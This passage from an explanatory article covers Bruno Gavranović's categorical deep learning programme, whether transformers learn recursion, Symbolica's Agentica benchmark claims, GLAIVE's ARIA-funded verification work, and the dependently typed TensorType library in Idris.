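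The main text reports no experiment. All the architectures it derives existed already, so the derivations can't show that the theory would lead to better ones. The authors hypothesise that it will eventually yield networks that learn only well-typed programs or verifiably correct arguments. VentureBeat wrote that the paper "mathematically demonstrated" how Symbolica's approach could supersede geometric deep learning. The paper did show that the newer theory is more general, but that does not make a network more accurate or reduce the computation needed to train it.

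### Can a transformer learn recursion?

The practical case for the programme depended on a weakness in existing networks. After announcing the finished thesis in March 2024, Gavranović argued on the category theorists' discussion server that transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, have no built-in bias towards structural recursion, in which a function calls itself on smaller pieces of its input. A transformer might learn such a function for 10 or perhaps 20 steps, but would eventually fail. Gavranović compared this to approximating a curve with rectangles, which fits well near the data but is unreliable elsewhere. Gavranović added in a comment on Baez's April 2024 post that transformers do learn some symmetries. Gavranović cited the same kind of evidence both times, and the comment links to two studies.

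In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?* (2023), Zhang, Tigges and colleagues trained very small transformers, with two encoder layers and two decoder layers. One task was to add 1 to a binary number. The recursive rule is to change a final 0 to 1 or, if the last digit is 1, to change it to 0 and add 1 to the rest, so 1011 becomes 1100. The network instead learned a shortcut. It found where the run of final 1s began, copied the digits before the 0 that had to change, wrote a 1 in its place and filled the rest with 0s. This fails for a number such as 1111, which has no 0 to change and should become 10000. With digits in the usual order, the network got all such numbers wrong, and 91% of all its failures were answers missing one 0, an error the researchers could predict from the shortcut.

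They also tested the networks on trees. For a tree with $a$ at the top, $c$ on the left and $t$ on the right, a preorder traversal visits the top first and gives $a, c, t$. The tree is written down in the same order, so a network can copy the letters and skip the brackets. An inorder traversal gives $c, a, t$, so the network has to hold back $a$ until the left side is finished. The networks handled preorder on trees they had never seen but failed completely on inorder, although they could learn single steps of it.

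Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, asked how much data a transformer needs to combine skills it already has. They trained LLaMA models of about 150 million weights from scratch on four tasks and their sub-tasks. In one task the model gets a string of words, follows a chain in which the last two letters of each word match the first two of the next, and outputs the right-hand neighbour of every word it reaches. The model learned each sub-task perfectly. Learning the combination took about a million examples, roughly ten times as many as all the sub-tasks together, and training on the sub-tasks gave no significant benefit.

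They also prompted models that were already trained. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro scored 0% on the word-chain task, even with worked examples. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 70% when given a description of the procedure. When GPT-4 could write and run code, 2 of 20 sampled answers were correct.

The first study supports Gavranović's argument better than the second. Zhang and colleagues identified the shortcut and showed where it fails, though only in tiny networks. Thomm and colleagues found that learning was very inefficient, but with enough data their model did learn the task. They also prove, assuming P ≠ NP, that on some datasets networks that memorise their training examples need far more data than an ideal learner, but these datasets may not include ordinary problems. Neither study compared a transformer with a network designed from the algebra of the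 data, which is the comparison needed to test Gavranović's argument. The nearest thing is a small search program in the second study, which learned the word-chain task from a single example, but the researchers had given it the sub-tasks as ready-made operations.

The narrow claim has held up. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) points out that a transformer does not call itself. It has a fixed number of layers, so one pass allows only a fixed number of sequential steps, however deep the problem. In 2026, researchers were still trying to explain why transformers struggle with nesting deeper than in their training examples.

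In practice, however, a language model is rarely limited to one pass. If it writes down 3, then 3.5, then 2.75, each pass can use the earlier results, and the number of steps can grow with the list. It can also write a two-line program for the fold and run it. The Python interpreter then does the recursion, so a correct answer shows that the model can write the program, not that its weights carry out the procedure.

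Both methods have improved enormously since 2024. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on games outside the public set when it could carry forward only its notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. It wrote its notes in a compact symbolic shorthand it had made up for the games. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners. These games don't measure recursion depth, so they don't test the claim about a single pass. But the results are strong evidence against the broader hope that machines would need a new architecture to reason well.

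### The dispute over hype

Khosla admitted to not understanding the position paper, but said that an idea is important when very smart people gravitate to it. On the category theorists' server, Morgan Rogers replied with the hope that the field would not be "beached by a tech hype tide", but allowed that success might at least bring in public money. Another member asked how much of the $30 million would go to fellow category theorists. Gavranović said that the worry about hype was justified and that overpromising was easy, but that the team was trying hard to stay grounded. Gavranović added that Khosla might not know the insights behind category theory, but the team did. The money, Gavranović said, was for research, staff and computing, and Symbolica was hiring category theorists.

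Baez worried more about what would happen if the technology worked than about hype. Under his post, a reader mocked Morgan's reported complaint that deep learning couldn't "scale to infinity and solve all problems". Gavranović replied that the quotation lost a lot of nuance, and that the real question was how many examples an architecture needs to learn a task. That is a much better question, and experiments can answer it, but the position paper includes no attempt to do so.

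In June 2025 another reader asked which concrete machine learning problems category theory was solving. Baez answered that it was better at the abstract ones. Gavranović's reply about staying grounded fairly describes the paper, which labels its larger hopes as hypotheses, but is harder to reconcile with Morgan's interviews from the same month.

### Agentica

By 2026 Symbolica was promoting a quite different project, Agentica, which it opened to the public in March. *Introducing Agentica* (2026) describes it as a tool for building long-running agents with "the latest off-the-shelf models". On its undated page *Building Reasoning Machines*, Symbolica blames the architecture shared by such models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for their common limitations, and promises to redesign machine learning from the ground up.

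Agentica gives a language model a persistent Python session in which it can write and run code, keep the results and start further agents for parts of the job. Symbolica tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The agent writes its proposed rule as a program, which it can check against the examples and revise. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already scored 79.03% on the public puzzles without Agentica, at $3.81 a puzzle, and scored 85.28% with it, at $6.94 a puzzle. The older Opus 4.5 gained more, going from 28.15% to 49.58%.

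On the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08% for Opus 4.6 with Agentica. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 of the 25 public games for about $1,005, whereas Opus 4.6 without Agentica had scored 0.25% for $8,900. On Hacker News, lairv, who started the discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, passed on Symbolica's assurance that the setup was not specific to the benchmark. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. A developer of early versions of Agentica defended the work, arguing that the library is general but any application needs its own tools, and that instructions for using them belong in the prompt.

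Both can be right, because Chollet was judging the program that played the games and the developer was mainly defending the library it was built on. Chollet's point matters more for interpreting the score, because ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how a system handles games nobody prepared it for, and people had prepared this system. Other commenters pointed out that the public games are for development and are easier than the private ones. The 36% was therefore achieved by a model with human help on the easier games, and comparing it with 0.25% overstates what a general-purpose tool contributed.

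There is no evidence that Gavranović worked on Agentica. Symbolica names Victoria Klein as the author of the ARC-AGI-2 report and thanks four colleagues, none of them Gavranović. Lessard had left the previous October. None of the three announcements mentions category theory or the text model that Symbolica's engineers were building in 2024.

The Agentica scores therefore don't test categorical deep learning. The recursion in Agentica happens in Python and in agents that start other agents, so the scores can't show whether a network learns better with the structure of lists or trees built in. They do weaken Morgan's commercial argument from 2024, since Symbolica got these results from the kind of model it had set out to replace.

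## Work with GLAIVE and the TensorType library

Symbolica came to build agents on other companies' models. Gavranović returned to an older plan to build neural networks in Idris, where the compiler checks them before they run. On 7 May 2025, posting as bgavran, he announced a prototype, explaining that he had always wanted someone to write such a framework and "maybe that someone has to be me". The prototype implemented a generalised transformer from a February 2025 post that appeared on both GLAIVE's blog and that of the CyberCat Institute, a group working on categorical cybernetics (CyberCat Institute, 2025).

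In November 2025 Gavranović (2025) wrote of "exciting research progress with Glaive" during a visit to Scotland. By April 2026 bgavran (2026) was using "we" for the lab, describing new work that "we've been getting quite excited about at GLAIVE". The public record does not include the date Gavranović left Symbolica or a job title at GLAIVE, so the prototype may date from before or after the move.

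### GLAIVE and Safeguarded AI

The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification received funding from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that pays for ambitious research, through a £59 million programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the programme as an attempt to have AI agents model and verify critical systems. The programme needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what must or must not happen in it, and a certificate. The certificate is an argument that a controller placed in that world meets the specification, and a computer can check this argument quickly.

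GLAIVE was one of 22 teams working on the theory. Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs led its project, with Andre Videla and Dylan Braithwaite. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they aimed to design a type theory, the basis of a programming language, for writing functors and other categorical constructions directly. ARIA does not list Gavranović on this project, although two former co-authors, Fabio Zanasi and Matteo Capucci, led other projects in the programme.

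ARIA now lists the GLAIVE project as closed. The closure is little evidence of the work's quality, because the programme changed direction. John Baez writes in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* that all but a few theory teams "have been cut off from the main project" and can do whatever they want. He adds that Master will build one of the programme's example applications.

### Shapes and positions

The prototype grew into TensorType. In machine learning, a tensor is a block of numbers arranged along one or more axes, such as a row of six numbers or a grid with two rows and three columns, which can be viewed as a vector of vectors. In Python, a programmer who tries to multiply a 2-by-3 grid by a 4-by-3 grid usually discovers the mistake when the program reaches that line, perhaps hours into a run.

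In Idris 2, dependent types let the type of a grid include its size. Matrix multiplication then has the type

$$\text{Tensor}\,[i,j] \times \text{Tensor}\,[j,k] \to \text{Tensor}\,[i,k].$$

Because $j$ appears twice, the compiler rejects the faulty multiplication before the program runs. The idea was not new, and in March 2025 Gavranović had come across spidr, an Idris library for machine learning with dependent types.

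TensorType also allows tensors that aren't rectangular. It describes every data structure as a container, with a set of shapes $S$ and, for each shape $s$, a set of positions $P(s)$ that can hold data. Filling a container with numbers means choosing a shape $s$ and assigning a number to each position in $P(s)$. A vector of length 3 has one shape with three positions. A list has one shape for each length $n$, with $n$ positions. The shapes of a binary tree are the trees without their numbers.

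Containers also compose. A shape of $C \circ D$ consists of a shape of $C$ and a choice of a shape of $D$ for each of its positions. A position in the composite is a position in the outer shape paired with a position in the inner shape chosen for it. Composing a vector of length 2 with a vector of length 3 gives exactly one shape with six positions, a 2-by-3 grid. Composing lists with lists gives ragged arrays, whose rows can have different lengths.

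In an abstract for the 2026 Applied Category Theory conference, Gavranović (2026), in *TensorType*, defines a tensor by repeating this composition:

$$\text{Tensor}\,[C_1,\dots,C_n] = C_1 \circ (C_2 \circ \cdots (C_n \circ \text{Scalar})).$$

Here Scalar is the container with one shape and one position. The definition is a fold over a list of containers, similar to the fold that turned $[1,2,3]$ into 2.75, and takes one line of Idris. If all the containers are vectors, it gives the tensors Python programmers already use.

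### A path that does not exist

In the *TensorType* code guide, bgavran gives the example of a tree with 60 at the top. On the left is 7, which has −42 and 46 below it, and on the right is 2, which is a leaf. The positions in this tree are paths. At a leaf, the only path is to stop. At a branching point, a path can stop or continue into the left or right subtree.

Going right and stopping gives 2. Going right twice is impossible because the first step reaches a leaf, where the only option is to stop. The type of positions in this tree therefore has no value "right, then right", and a program that uses one doesn't compile. The compiler can detect this error because the tree is written in the program. If the tree is known only at run time, the program has to check the path first, and the compiler can require that check.

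TensorType allows some operations only on certain containers. Transposition, which swaps a grid's rows and columns, requires containers with a single shape, because transposing a ragged array twice may not restore the original. For example, if the rows are $[a]$ and $[b,c,d]$, reading down the columns gives $[a,b]$, $[c]$ and $[d]$, but doing the same again gives $[a,c,d]$ and $[b]$. Dot products don't require a single shape, and the library defines one even between a tree with five numbers and a tree with three.

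These operations are enough to rebuild attention, the part of a transformer that compares items by dot products and uses the results to take weighted averages. The items are normally in a sequence, but CyberCat Institute extended attention to functions, graphs and probability distributions using applicative functors, which provide a general way to combine the contents of two structures. TensorType can express this version, but such a network won't necessarily learn well.

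### Reshaping without copying

Suppose a vector holds the numbers 0 to 5 and a program needs them as two rows of three. Counting from zero, the program can find the entry at position $(i,j)$ in the grid at position $3i+j$ in the vector. For example, the entry at $(1,2)$ is at position 5, which holds the number 5. This rule lets the program use the vector as a grid without moving any data.

In TensorType, the rule is a dependent lens. The forward map turns the old shape into the new one, and the backward map turns each new position into an old one. The same construction lists the values in the tree above from left to right. Position 0 in the list maps to the path "left, left", position 1 maps to "left", and so on, so the list is −42, 7, 46, 60, 2. This is the inorder traversal that the small transformers of Zhang and colleagues failed to learn on unfamiliar trees. In TensorType, a programmer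 specifies the traversal exactly, so the network doesn't need to learn it.

Gavranović says that reshaping takes constant time regardless of the tensor's size, and presents this as a by-product of the design. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, can already reshape the vector without copying it. It stores strides, the distances in memory between neighbouring elements along each axis (here, 3 to the next row and 1 to the next column). TensorType's claimed advantage is that its reshaping mechanism also works for trees, without a separate system of strides.

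Making the new view takes constant time, but reading from it still requires applying the rule. After ten reshapes, each read may have to go through ten rules unless the software simplifies them. According to TensorType's code documentation, the current method for rectangular tensors is to flatten the tensor, change its type and unflatten it, without touching the contents.

The abstract gives no measurements of speed or learning. A February 2026 copy of the guide calls the library "not yet performant" and lists automatic differentiation and weight updates as planned features. So at that stage TensorType could describe a transformer but had no built-in way to train one.

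Some of the missing theory appeared that month in *Autodiff through function types* (2026), a CyberCat Institute post on joint work with Gavranović. It extends backpropagation to programs that pass functions around as data, using the same kind of lenses as the doctoral thesis. The derivation is new, but the method was already known, and according to the post the idea "sounds like it should revolutionise machine learning, but then doesn't".

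### Networks that write proofs

In a conference abstract, Gavranović argues that AI systems increasingly work with proofs, algebraic expressions and programs, which all have a tree structure. Researchers usually flatten them into sequences first, which Gavranović thinks throws away information that could guide learning.

The abstract also promises support for interaction protocols, which containers suit well. A shape can represent a message, and its positions the possible replies. In a composite of two containers, the second message can depend on the reply to the first. For example, an AI agent working with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, might suggest splitting a problem into cases, then choose its next step based on which cases remain.

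In April 2026 Gavranović set out a plan for training such systems in an essay, *Types and Neural Networks*. As the Japanese technology site TechFeed summarised his argument, a language model produces a list of tokens and a separate program checks the types. If the answer must be a character or a number and the model begins with "[1, 2", the answer is wrong from the opening bracket. A system that generates, compiles and tries again detects the error only when it compiles the finished answer.

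Constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens as the model generates text. If the model gives a blocked token a probability of 90% and two valid ones 6% and 4%, the system rescales the last two to 60% and 40%. The result has the right type, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it still assigns the invalid token the highest probability before blocking, and its probabilities for the valid tokens may be a poor guide to which one is right.

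Gavranović wants the network to learn the choice itself, so the network gives a probability and a candidate value for each option. If it answered only yes or no and the program then followed one branch, a small change in the weights would usually leave the answer the same, and the gradient would be zero. With probabilities, if the right answer is a character and the network gives that option a probability of 0.3, the loss is $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.2. Raising the probability to 0.7 lowers the loss to about 0.36, so gradient descent can correct the choice. Every output has a valid type throughout, because the network chooses only among valid options.

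This work began, bgavran writes, with the question of how to train a network to generate a dependent pair, in which the type of the second part depends on the first. The network might, for example, choose a length $n$ and then produce a vector with exactly $n$ entries. Generating whole programs is much harder. Gavranović regards the remaining work as mainly software engineering. He has said that an implementation supports the idea and that there are plans to release it.

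The essay also compares GPT-4 with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which builds the rules of chess into training and plays far better with fewer than 60 million weights. The essay put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights and said this was about 30 times as many, but a reader pointed out that it is about 30,000 times as many. Even with the right figure, the comparison is weak evidence for types, because the built-in rules are only one of several differences between the systems. AlphaZero trained only on board games, which end in a clear win or a draw, and it searches ahead before it moves, while GPT-4 learned chess from text.

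A more serious objection is that restricting a network to typed programs could cut it off from most of the text that language models learn from, which is part of why they write code well. Gavranović replies that tokens are fine for ordinary language, but that programs have a known structure and there is no reason to train a model without it. Only a comparison on the same programming tasks could show which point matters more. His essay starts from the fact that networks already write more and more code in the dependently typed languages Idris, Lean and Agda, so a typed network would have to be cheaper to run or more reliable than those models.

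### The cost of precision

Gavranović answers people who find dependent types too complicated by saying that these types reveal complexity rather than add it. Matrix multiplication needs matching sizes whether or not anyone writes them down. That is true, but writing them down can be a lot of work. For example, joining a vector of length $n$ to one of length $m$ gives a vector of length $n+m$. If the next function expects length $m+n$, and the two numbers aren't known at compile time, Idris requires a proof that the sums are equal, which the program relies on but the programmer already knew.

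Šinkarovs, who builds neural networks in Agda, says this approach requires programmers to rewrite existing libraries, supply the proofs, and find a way to run the result efficiently. Šinkarovs also reports that a small image network built this way performs on par with leading alternatives, so these requirements aren't always prohibitive. Šinkarovs has also been developing a container-based account of tensors with Pierre Hyvernat and Gavranović's doctoral supervisor, Neil Ghani (Ghani, Hyvernat and Šinkarovs 2025, in *Containers*).

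TensorType has the usability problem too. According to its documentation, using the one-line fold directly requires "burdensome shape annotations everywhere", so Gavranović wrapped the fold in another type to help the compiler fill them in. Pyrefly's *tensor shapes in the type system* (2026) describes an experimental feature that checks tensor shapes in ordinary Python code, which may soon give Python programmers an easier option. For people who use only rectangular tensors, this removes much of the reason to learn Idris. The case for TensorType therefore depends heavily on whether networks benefit from trees and other non-rectangular shapes.

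### Types and safe behaviour

A type can guarantee that a cat detector takes 3,072 numbers and returns a probability. But a detector with random weights has the same type as a trained one, so checking the type can't show whether it recognises cats. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes TorchLean, software that brings networks into the proof assistant Lean, and states that TorchLean's checks of a network's structure and types don't prove the network correct on every input.

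Dependent types can express stronger requirements. In March 2025 Gavranović wrote about the surprising fact that there is a type of sorted lists. A function with this output type can never return $[3,1,2]$, but it could return an empty list every time unless the type also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input. For a trained network, someone would have to define safe behaviour and then prove that a function with perhaps billions of weights meets the definition. ARIA's certificates are meant for that proof, which TensorType doesn't attempt.

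No direct public statement by Gavranović on AI risk or governance has been found. The closest is a 2024 comment in which Gavranović suggested that deep learning should aim for models that understand the world in robust, generalisable and "verifiable" ways.
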